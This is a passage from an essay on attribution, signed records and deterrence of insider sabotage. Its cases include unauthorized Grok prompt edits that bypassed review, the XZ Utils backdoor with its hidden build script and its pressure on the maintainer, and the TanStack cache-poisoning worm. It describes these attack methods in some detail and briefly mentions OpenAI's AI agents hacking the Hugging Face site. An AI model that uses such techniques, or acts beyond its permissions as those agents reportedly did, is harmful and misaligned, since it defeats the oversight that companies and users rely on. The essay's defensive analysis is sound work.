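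The reported dispute was about the fifth condition. The engineer said he had thought the data was no longer useful. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to run models for an acquaintance on the company's computers and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. In March 2026 the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court upheld the sentence. A signature on the deletion command would have linked the command to him, but the evidence about his intentions came from his private messages.

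Insiders also remain a concern at the leading American companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and prosecutors charged him over a recording device hidden in an executive meeting room. The charge does not concern any change to a model, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

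### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model. It is ordinary text, usually no more than a few pages, and a new version can affect every conversation as soon as the servers load it. Grok replies publicly to users who mention it on the social network X, so many people soon see the effects of a bad prompt.

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok was leaving out unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, xAI's founder. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

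In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement the next day that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on May 14 at about 3:15 AM PST. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

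xAI could therefore establish roughly when the change took effect and that it had not gone through the required review. Even the time is slightly ambiguous, because California was on daylight time in May, and 3:15 PST was 4:15 on the clocks there. A log that records all times in UTC avoids the problem.

Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that the statement did not name the person who made the change. In February xAI had blamed an unnamed employee. In May it mentioned only a modification, but its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that it suspected an employee. The public record does not show whether xAI knew who it was, whether that person acted alone or on instructions, or whether anyone faced consequences.

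xAI also did not explain how the author got around the review. Perhaps reviewers were supposed to approve each change, but the system accepted changes without their approval. The author may also have used an emergency override or edited the prompt directly on a server. An override would normally leave a log entry with the person's name, while an edit on the server might leave only a login record, as at ByteDance.

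xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised additional, unspecified checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company also said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

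### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

The prompt on GitHub is a copy that Grok's servers don't have to use, so someone can change the prompt on the servers without changing the copy. If someone had done that in May with the GitHub page already in place, readers of the page would have seen nothing unusual while Grok kept giving strange answers. A signature on the published file would not help, because it would show only who published the copy.

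Users can ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt, and sometimes it will. But a prompt can include an instruction to keep it secret, and the chatbot may produce a plausible but false prompt. A company can also influence the answers in other ways, such as by filtering the web pages that the chatbot reads before it replies.

A signed deployment record would connect the approved text to the servers. Suppose Ana works on a chatbot and wants to change its prompt, and her colleague Ben reviews it. The entry might look like this:

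```
service          public reply bot
new prompt       hash 8c1f...
replaces         hash 27aa...
takes effect     14 May, 10:15 UTC
author           Ana, with signature
approver         Ben, with signature
```

Before a server loads a prompt, it hashes the text and looks for a matching entry with two valid signatures. It also stores the hash with each reply it sends. When a user complains about a strange answer, investigators can look up the hash, retrieve the exact prompt and see who wrote and approved it. Parts that vary, such as today's date, would need separate treatment because they would change the hash.

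The record would also help investigators test what a change caused. A few days after the May incident, Grok questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) initially reported that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the May 14 change, but xAI later said it was. With the old and new prompts and their hashes, staff could ask the same model the same question many times under each prompt and compare the answers.

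All of this helps the company more than the public. An outsider who compares the published prompt with the deployment record still has to trust that the servers perform the check. Secure hardware like that in Atlas could in principle attest which program is running and which prompt it has loaded. Users could then compare the attested prompt hash with the hash of the text on GitHub, and the two would differ if even one word had been changed.

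### The five conditions at xAI

| Condition | What xAI disclosed | What a signed deployment record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | The approximate time of the May change | An entry for every prompt, if servers refuse those without one |
| Valid signature | No mention of signatures | Proof that a particular key approved this exact text |
| Key bound to a real person | An unnamed employee in February, nobody in May | A name for investigators, if each key belongs to one employee |
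| Sole use | Nothing | Little, unless the key is in a device that requires a touch |
| Knowledge | That the May change broke company policy | Nothing directly |

The last condition is easier to judge for a prompt than for a dataset, because someone who adds a sentence to a prompt has almost certainly read it. That person may still misjudge its effect. xAI said the May change concerned one political topic, and the person who made it may not have expected Grok to raise that topic in unrelated conversations. Outsiders can't tell without the text of the change or a statement from that person.

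### Tracing a change and blocking it

With actor signatures, xAI could have identified the key behind the May change in minutes. ByteDance would still have had to find the altered library first, but one check against a signed list of approved software would have replaced months of searching. A signature alone would not have stopped either change from taking effect. If a company only records signatures, an employee can sign a harmful prompt and the servers will still load it, with the employee's name attached.

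Whether two-person approval blocks the change depends largely on where the company enforces it. xAI had a review process, but someone changed the live prompt without completing it. If a server loads any text it finds on its disk, a rule in the code repository can't keep it from loading an unapproved prompt. The server itself has to check for both signatures, and no single employee should be able to switch that check off.

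Such a rule could delay urgent fixes. If Grok starts insulting people at night, an engineer should be able to respond without waiting for a colleague. One solution is to let one person restore a recently approved prompt but require two people for any new text. That would have been enough in February 2025, when xAI only had to undo a change. Allowing only recent versions to be restored prevents the kind of rollback that gittuf guards against.

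Approval is harder to require for research. Ben can read a new sentence in a prompt within a minute, but researchers may change their training code dozens of times a day, and few would accept a delay each time. A company could let them change their own experiments freely and require approval only for software on machines that other people use. If the colleagues' account is right, this rule would have stopped the altered library from running at ByteDance. A reviewer would probably have rejected the edit, because it looked plainly deliberate to the engineers who eventually found it.

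Blocking a change is more useful when the damage is hard to undo. xAI could restore the old prompt quickly, although users had already seen the replies. ByteDance's researchers could not get back the months they had spent looking for faults. In Beijing, someone deleted 89 terabytes with a traceable command, and a valid signature on that command would not have saved any of the data. A rule that one person can't delete another department's files would have prevented the deletion. A much simpler measure, disabling the old account on the day the company said the department would lose access, would also have prevented it.

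## Whether being traceable deters people

Because a signature alone doesn't block a harmful change, signing by itself can prevent sabotage only by persuading people not to try. Economists usually describe that decision as a calculation, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A would-be saboteur compares the gain with the expected penalty:

```
expected penalty = chance of detection x chance of attribution x penalty
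```

Detection here means that the company notices the sabotage, which has to happen before attribution can begin. Suppose an engineer considers the penalty, mainly a ruined career and perhaps prison, as bad as losing $1 million. Suppose also that at first the company notices one case in five and finds the culprit in half of those.

| Controls | Detection | Attribution | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty |
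|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 50% | 10% | $100,000 |
| Signed changes | 20% | 95% | 19% | $190,000 |
| Better detection | 60% | 50% | 30% | $300,000 |
| Both | 60% | 95% | 57% | $570,000 |

Signing nearly doubles the expected penalty, but an engineer who stood to gain $250,000 would still go ahead. Better detection alone would deter that engineer. While the company detects only 20 percent of cases, even perfect attribution can't raise the chance of getting caught above 20 percent. Signatures help more when detection is better. They raise the chance of getting caught by 9 percentage points when the company detects 20 percent of cases and by 27 points when it detects 60 percent.

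Signatures do little to help detect a poisoned batch that an insider signed with their own key. Poisoned data is so hard to find that the real detection rate for such an attack could be far below 20 percent. If it were 1 percent, signing would raise the insider's chance of getting caught from 0.5 percent to 0.95 percent.

Detection can also reduce what a saboteur gains. A company that finds a backdoor can retrain the model to remove it, and the saboteur can then no longer use it, even if nobody learns who put it there.

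Staff who overestimate how closely the company checks its data may hold back from tampering with it even when they are unlikely to be caught. But the people best placed to poison a dataset often know how rarely anyone checks it.

### Theft-monitoring software in 392 restaurants

There are too few known cases of sabotage at AI companies to measure deterrence, so the best evidence comes from more common kinds of misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five American chains that installed software to detect theft by servers. In the most common scheme, a server takes a customer's payment for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and keeps one of the two payments. The software searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

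The vendor installed the software at different restaurants at different times, depending on its installers' schedule, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that already had it with restaurants still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the software on older sales records, which let the researchers count earlier thefts that managers had never seen.

After installation, detectable theft fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by much more, about 7 percent or $2,975 a week, either because servers put more effort into selling or because they had been stealing far more than the software could detect. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behavior, not from thieves leaving, and the journal version of *Cleaning House* reached the same conclusion. Managers rarely fired anyone, partly because they would have had to replace so many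 servers. Most let the staff know about the software instead, so the servers were responding to a penalty that managers seldom imposed.

The study covers only thefts blatant enough for the software to identify, and some servers may have switched to other ways of stealing. More than three-quarters of the detectable theft continued, even though the weekly reports named the people responsible. Even before the software was installed, the sales system recorded which server handled each bill. The software mostly added a way to find suspicious bills, so the study is better evidence for the deterrent effect of detection than of signatures.

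Servers who steal also take the risk repeatedly, while a saboteur may need to add poisoned documents only once. If each week of stealing carries a 5 percent chance of getting caught, a server who steals every week for a year has a 93 percent chance of getting caught at least once.

### What university employees said they would do

Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, came closer to testing the effect of being identifiable. They surveyed 318 employees of a large private university who used its student records system. Each employee read about someone who looked up records against the rules, then saw four versions of the system's login screen and rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they would intend to do the same under each version. The screens showed different combinations of four features: the employee's own photo and name,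 a log of user activity, a sign that someone was auditing users, and a display of colleagues who were online.

Every feature made people feel more accountable. On a scale spanning 18 points, the activity log added 1.21 points, the sign of an audit 1.12, the photo and name 0.79, and the online colleagues 0.32. Each additional point was associated with a 0.187-point drop in the intention to break the rules. The extra accountability from all four features would therefore lower the intention by about 0.6 points out of 10, though the features may also have worked in other ways. Vance and colleagues call the effect of accountability very large, but they based this on the full range of changes in their data, not on the change the features produced.

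A name on the screen had less effect than evidence of logging and auditing. If the same is true of signing keys, a company that issues keys but never visibly reviews the log would lose much of the deterrent effect.

The survey measured what people said they would do rather than their actual behavior. Only 27 percent of the employees invited completed it, and those who snoop in student records may have been less likely to respond. Looking up a record without permission is also much less serious than sabotaging a model. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013), likewise found that identifiability and awareness of logging reduced people's intentions to break access rules.

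### Certainty and severity of punishment

In the calculation, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of getting caught. A 10 percent chance of ten years in prison and a 50 percent chance of two years both come to one expected year. An employer could then save money by checking rarely and punishing harshly. Becker described this strategy, but Pierce and colleagues note that companies seldom use it.

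Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime more reliably than a longer sentence. Pierce and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment at call centers, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and others, in which a higher risk of an audit led some workers to report fewer made-up donations. Vance and colleagues cite a review that found inconsistent results from threatening employees with sanctions, and they warn that harsh measures can damage morale or provoke staff into doing the opposite of what the rules require.

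For an AI company, this is a reason to spend more effort on catching saboteurs than on drafting severe penalties.

### The Eaton kill switch

Davis Lu, a software developer, sabotaged his employer's network with code that came close to naming him. He worked from 2007 to 2019 for a company that The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, a power management business based in Ohio. A 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his access to systems. *Developer gets 4 years for activating network "kill switch"* (Belanger, 2025) reported that Lu expected to lose his job.

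By August 2019 Lu had introduced code that crashed servers by starting new tasks until no capacity remained. He had also deleted colleagues' profile files and written a "kill switch" to lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. He called it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. When the company put him on leave on September 9, the kill switch locked out thousands of users around the world.

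The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025) describes several pieces of evidence against the man sentenced. The kill switch had his initials in its name and depended on the status of his account. His search history included ways to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. He had deleted encrypted data on the day he had to hand in his laptop. The announcement does not explain which clue first led investigators to him.

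Police arrested Lu in April 2021, a jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. Detection was almost certain, because the company could hardly overlook thousands of locked-out users. Attribution was also likely, because few other people had a reason to write code that protected Lu's account. These risks did not deter him. His searches suggest that he hoped to cover his tracks, and a sentence that came six years after the sabotage may have been easy to ignore at the time.

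A signature on the code would have led investigators to Lu sooner, but it probably would not have deterred him, since he put his own initials in the code's name. A second reviewer might have asked why the company's software checked whether one employee still had an account.

The case can't show how often deterrence works. People who consider sabotage and decide against it leave no court records.

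### People with little to fear from a signature

Signing probably deters people most when they have a career to protect and only a modest reason to cause harm, and less when they have less to lose. For example, an engineer who resents a colleague may decide not to spoil a training run after remembering that the change will be signed.

A foreign agent may leave the country before anyone notices the damage. Suppose the only penalty left is losing a job that the agent values at $20,000 and already planned to leave. A 57 percent chance of getting caught then amounts to an expected penalty of $11,400, which a government could easily reimburse.

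Prosecutors can still reach a suspect who stays, such as the OpenAI engineer arrested over the hidden recording device. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, court filings also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. No court has convicted him, and the reported charge does not involve working for a government.

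Employees who expect to be gone soon, as Lu did, don't fear dismissal, though they may still fear prison. Poisoning data suits them better than planting a kill switch, because the harm may not appear until long after they have left.

After a company introduces signing, a culprit who uses a colleague's key could be less likely to be identified than before. Without signatures, investigators might consider everyone who had access to the dataset. If the change carries Ana's valid signature, they may look only at Ana. If the chance of identifying the culprit after detecting the change fell from 50 to 10 percent, the culprit's overall chance of getting caught would be only 6 percent, even with a 60 percent chance of detection.

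Executives who can steer the investigation have little to fear even from a signature that identifies them correctly, unless an outside body can demand answers without their permission.

### Caution among honest employees

Most people who sign changes intend no harm, but the system burdens them too. Vance and colleagues cite research linking accountability to more careful thinking, greater conformity and less willingness to take risks. These effects are useful when employees handle student records, but a researcher at an AI company may need to try 50 unusual changes to the training data to find one that improves the model. If each failure is permanently recorded under the researcher's name, the researcher may decide it is safer to try fewer. Vance and colleagues also note that people who expect others to judge them can produce less creative work in groups.

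Some restaurant managers avoided confronting servers named in the theft reports because they feared resentment and lower productivity. The software's designers let it miss many thefts so that it would rarely flag an innocent server. An AI company could similarly review only changes to shared datasets and released models, not private experiments. It could also promise not to use the log to assess performance, though this would help only if employees believed it.

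### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

A signed record can also expose someone who reports wrongdoing. Suppose Ana tells a regulator that her company weakened a safety filter and later hid it. The log shows that only four people, including Ana, wrote or approved changes to the filter. If the regulator's questions reveal details that only those four would know, the company can narrow its suspects to them.

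A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might worry about this, although no public evidence suggests that signatures were involved. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed dismissing three safety researchers, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents hacked the Hugging Face site.

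Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's security team questioned three researchers about a suspected leak of model designs. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher. A week later, the company fired all three.

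OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, but it did not disclose the details.

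The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

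Better records might settle parts of this. An access log could show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, and a dated request could confirm that she had asked for her access to be removed. Neither could show whether she opened a sensitive email by mistake, as she says, or whether Korbak's conversations with METR went beyond what his job allowed.

The three fired researchers warned in an open letter that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who can't see the evidence may conclude that contact with outsiders is dangerous. That could make sabotage harder to detect, because a colleague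 who notices something odd is one of the few defenses against a saboteur who signs every change properly.

A company could reduce the risk by logging each signer's key number instead of their name. A separate office would hold the list that matches keys to people and would open an entry only for a stated investigation, with approval from someone outside the management chain. The office would also log each request, so that an auditor could check whether managers had used the records to hunt for a whistleblower. Investigators could still trace a saboteur. In a small team, though, colleagues could often guess whose key was whose.

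## A trusted maintainer with no known identity: XZ Utils, 2024

An office that matches keys to people can name a culprit only if it knows who those people are. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often don't know one another's real identities. In early 2024, a maintainer called "Jia Tan" released two versions of XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, that contained a backdoor. Tan signed both releases with a valid key, but the key didn't lead to a known person.

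*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used XZ Utils in Debian and Ubuntu, which are distributions, or ready-to-install versions, of the Linux operating system. Yet the project depended mainly on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin.

### From first patch to maintainer

Tan sent the project a harmless first patch on October 29, 2021, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Useful patches followed. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept them, and in early June wrote that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later someone called Dennis Ens expressed sympathy and urged him to hand the project over. Cox thinks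 both critics were probably invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Many of the email addresses involved have never turned up anywhere else, even in leaked data.

By the end of December 2022, Tan was merging changes directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could do this without anyone's approval. Over the following year Tan took over the releases, and in January 2024 gained control of the project's web page. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects.

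Tan added the hidden code to the repository on February 23, 2024, released version 5.6.0 the next day, and released 5.6.1 on March 9. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes how Tan then pressed Linux distributions to ship the new versions quickly.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test machine had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the XZ library and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. He warned Debian privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day.

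The backdoor interfered with OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. It let the holder of a particular private key run commands on a server without logging in. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH in a way that loaded the XZ library.

The bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's testing and unstable branches, the Fedora 40 beta and Fedora's development version. FOSS Force (2026) reports no confirmed cases of widespread exploitation. The backdoor would probably have reached ordinary servers within a few more months, and no signature check would have stopped it.

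### What Tan signed

Open-source projects often publish each version as a release archive, a compressed file containing the source code and some generated files that make the code easier to build. At XZ, whoever made an archive signed it with their own key. In his statement *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin confirmed that Tan had created and signed the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

| Item | Signed by | Malicious material |
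|---|---|---|
| Archives for 5.2.11 and 5.4.2 | Collin | None reported |
| Archives for 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 | Tan | None found in Collin's review |
| Archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Tan | Complete backdoor |
| Individual commits in Git | Nobody | Parts of the backdoor |

According to Cox's timeline, Tan built version 5.4.2. Collin, the other maintainer, says that he built and signed the archive himself and that Tan signed the Git tag. So even a project with two maintainers and signed releases can leave some doubt about who made what.

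Tan divided the backdoor between the archive and the repository. Most of the code was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The trigger was an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a standard script that runs when someone builds XZ from source. It extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the finished library. The altered script was only in the archive, so a developer reading the repository could not have found it, and anyone who built XZ straight from the repository got a clean library.

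### Comparing the archive with the repository

A simple comparison of the archive with the repository would have shown that only the archive contained the script. That alone would not have looked suspicious, because an XZ archive normally contains many generated files that the repository lacks. A reviewer would have had to compare each of those files with a trusted original.

An independent rebuild makes this easier. A second person generates the archive from the same commit on another computer and compares the two archives. The second computer would have used a standard copy of the script, so Tan's changes would have shown up as a difference.

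Collin had done almost exactly this a few months earlier, with the 5.4.5 release. He writes in his review of Tan's work, published by Tukaani, the group behind XZ Utils, that the files in the archive had the wrong owners and permissions. He suspected that Tan had run the wrong command, but Tan would not admit to such a simple mistake. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same check on 5.6.0 should have exposed the script.

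A rebuild rarely matches the original perfectly. Collin could not reproduce the PDF manuals exactly, because they contain timestamps and depend on the version of the software that made them. With newer tools, he had to add an option to reproduce some of the translation files. A project that wants to reject every mismatch automatically has to remove such differences first.

Neither check would have exposed the test files, which were the same in both places. The project had long noted that many test files were made by hand and had no readable source. While developers of GNU Guix, the package manager described earlier, were discussing a fix that Famulari (2024) had submitted in *libarchive: Fix a potential security issue*, one suggested taking source code from Git instead of archives. Another objected that the XZ repository had contained malicious material too. The first replied that using Git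 at least removes one step at which someone can add something.

That seems right. If distributions had built only from the repository, Tan would have had to put the trigger there, where anyone could read it, though they might still have missed it. Tan's other sabotage included a stray dot in a build file that silently disabled a security feature, and Git listed Collin as the committer of that change. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the dot. If he did, and XZ had required signed commits, Collin's valid signature would have been on sabotage he knew nothing about.

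AI companies have the same problem when they prepare a dataset for training. If an engineer packages the approved copy into training files on another machine, a signature on those files doesn't show that they match the approved copy. To check, a second machine can repeat the packaging from the approved copy and compare hashes.

### Finding everything else Tan had touched

After Freund published his findings, other projects needed to know what else Tan had changed. About six hours later, a libarchive developer wrote a fix for one of Tan's contributions. Famulari noted that libarchive's developers were reviewing all the code from Tan's account. On the same day, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of proposed Linux kernel changes that involved Tan. According to LWN, those changes would have named Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code but never reached the main version.

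The signatures helped people work out which archives to suspect. On the first day, Liguori (2024) warned against trusting even the project's old archives, assuming that the attacker had its signing key and could have replaced them. But Tan and Collin each had their own key, and only Collin had access to the project's main website. People who trusted Collin could therefore concentrate on the seven versions that Tan had signed, whereas a shared key would have made every archive suspect.

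Investigators had to rely on account names to trace individual changes, because nobody had signed the commits. Collin saw no sign of forged names, but the names did not always show who wrote a change. Tan had put one change in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work, and Collin had committed some of his own edits under Tan's name. GitHub's records also wrongly listed Collin as the person who closed the project's pull requests in April 2024, when GitHub itself had closed them.

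Listing the commits was much quicker than reviewing them. Collin published a first draft of his review on April 15. He published the finished version, along with clean releases, on May 29, two months after Freund's message. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits, but reviewers had to read hundreds of useful ones to be reasonably sure there were no others.

### A valid signature with nobody behind it

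The signatures on the two bad releases were valid, so the second condition held. The repository did not meet the first condition, a complete record, because it had no entry for the altered script. The signed archives preserved the script, so anyone could still examine it after the discovery.

The fifth condition, knowledge, is usually the hardest to establish, but here the evidence is strong. When testing tools began reporting errors caused by the backdoor, Tan announced a fix that was a distraction, then replaced the two test files and gave a false explanation for the new ones. Freund considered whether someone had taken over Tan's computer but thought it less likely, because Tan had been discussing the "fixes" on several mailing lists for weeks.

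Nothing connects the key to a real person, so the third condition failed and outsiders can't judge the fourth, sole use. One person may have run the account for over two years, or a team may have worked in shifts.

People looked for clues in the time zones Git recorded. Most of Tan's commits carried the offset used in China and Singapore, but a few carried Finland's. Colomar (2024) found ordinary explanations for the exceptions he examined and called the clue a "red herring". Down (2024) pointed out that Git doesn't verify these times and that any competent security agency would have disguised them.

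Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that the person behind the account has never been identified and may never be. The book was last updated in July 2026. Tan lost an account and a position of trust. GitHub also suspended the account of Collin, the innocent maintainer, for a few days and restored it on April 2.

### What stronger identity checks would cost

A project could ask each maintainer for proof of legal identity, such as a passport. Somebody would have to examine the documents and either store copies securely or record having seen them. The project could check only the people who can publish a release, of whom XZ had two, rather than everyone who sends a patch. If a foundation checked two people in each of the 1,000 most important projects, at an assumed $200 each, it would spend $400,000. Companies that depend on the software could easily afford that.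 But if a government was behind Tan, as some suspect, it could have supplied a genuine passport in a false name.

Meeting in person is harder to fake. Debian has traditionally asked new developers to have their keys signed by existing ones, who usually meet them and look at an identity document. An attacker then has to send somebody whom others will remember. This also makes joining harder for honest people, especially those who live far from other developers, can't get a visa or can't afford to travel.

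Employers can check references and criminal records and interview candidates. Collin had no budget for any of this and, as far as anyone knows, no other volunteer ready to take over. If he had insisted on a background check, a genuine helper might well have gone elsewhere.

Projects also have good reasons to let people contribute under a pseudonym. Some contributors would face trouble from an employer or a government if their names were public, and others have been stalked or harassed. Reviewers can judge a patch without knowing who wrote it. The Linux kernel project used to require real names, but in 2023 it changed its rule to ask for a "known identity", which can be an established pseudonym. A simple real-name rule would not have stopped Tan, because "Jia Tan" looks like a real name.

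Tan built a long record of good work and then gave it up for the backdoor. Pseudonyms are usually defended on the grounds that such a record gives their owners something to lose, but that does little to deter an attacker who never meant to keep the name.

Many users still want to know who they are relying on. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 meeting on government software said it was important to identify software developers and assess how far to trust them. A foundation could verify a maintainer's identity privately and publish only the pseudonym, but its list of real names would be a target for thieves.

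Another approach is to rely less on any one identity. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two of three parties to sign a release, for example the maintainer, someone from a distribution and a community auditor. Tan would then have needed a second signature. But whoever invented Kumar and Ens could also have invented an auditor. Requiring two keys protects a project only if different people hold them, so at least one approver has to be someone whose identity others have checked.

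### When an employer hires a false identity

North Korean workers have obtained many remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for their government. An AI company could be deceived in the same way, even though it seems better placed than Collin to check identities because it interviews its staff, pays them and sends them equipment.

In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The company had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, which came back clean because the applicant was using an American's stolen identity, with a photo altered by AI. When the laptop arrived, the worker began loading malware onto it. Security staff noticed and cut off the machine that evening.

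A year later, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used the identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. In December 2025, Amazon's security chief said the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

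Suppose an AI company mails such a worker a laptop and a hardware signing key that signs only when touched. Someone like Chapman could plug in the key and press it on request. Every change would then carry a valid signature that the company's records connect to a real American with a clean background check. After a sabotage, investigators would go to that American, who may never have heard of the company, whereas Tan's key didn't implicate anyone else.

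A company can make this much harder by handing over signing keys in person. Office staff would check the new employee's documents and, if the employee had agreed to be recorded in interviews, compare their face with the recordings. A remote worker could still send a stand-in, so someone who knows the employee from daily video calls should be in the room.

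## Valid signatures on malicious packages: the TanStack attack of May 2026

Checking an engineer's identity before issuing a signing key does not help if an intruder later uses the key. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, releases its packages through an automated build pipeline that signs them under its own identity, not a person's. On May 11, 2026, an intruder used that identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. These versions had valid attestations, which are signed statements about a package's source and build process.

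The malware was a worm. When someone installed an affected version, it searched the computer for passwords, access tokens and private keys and sent them to the attacker. It then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. By SLSA's count, the worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral AI.

Mistral (2026) found that an infected developer device was involved and that the attack had not affected its infrastructure. Nine of the bad versions were on npm and could not run because they referred to a missing file. A tenth, on the Python registry PyPI, was available for about three hours and stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it.

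### How outside code got into the pipeline

TanStack builds and releases its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated sequences of steps called workflows. One workflow measured how each proposed change would affect the size of the packages. Anyone could start it by opening a pull request, and it ran the proposed code inside the project's own security boundary. The workflow's author had seen the danger and restricted the workflow's permissions, but the restrictions did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's workflows share to save time.

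The attacker opened a pull request whose code put altered files in the cache, then removed its changes and closed it. Hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them.

The release workflow also had permission to request a login token. The token is a statement signed by GitHub that a certain workflow is running in a certain repository, just as Google can confirm that Ana controls her account. npm accepts this token in place of a password, which is called trusted publishing. The malware took the token from the computer's memory and published the packages itself. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests that came before it.

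TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 10, 17:16 | The attacker copies the repository under a misleading name |
| May 11, 10:49 | The attacker opens the pull request |
| 11:29 | The altered files enter the cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties and closes the pull request |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, and a release run starts |
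| 19:20 | The malware publishes the first batch, and the run ends in failure |
| 19:26 | The malware publishes a second batch from another run, which also fails |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the malware |
| About 21:30 | The maintainers have found the way in and emptied the caches |

TanStack concluded that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the workflow that ran strangers' code, the shared cache and the token that the build could access. None of them was new, and a researcher had documented this kind of cache attack in 2024. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack admitted it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about the risky workflow setting for years.

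### Why the attestations were valid

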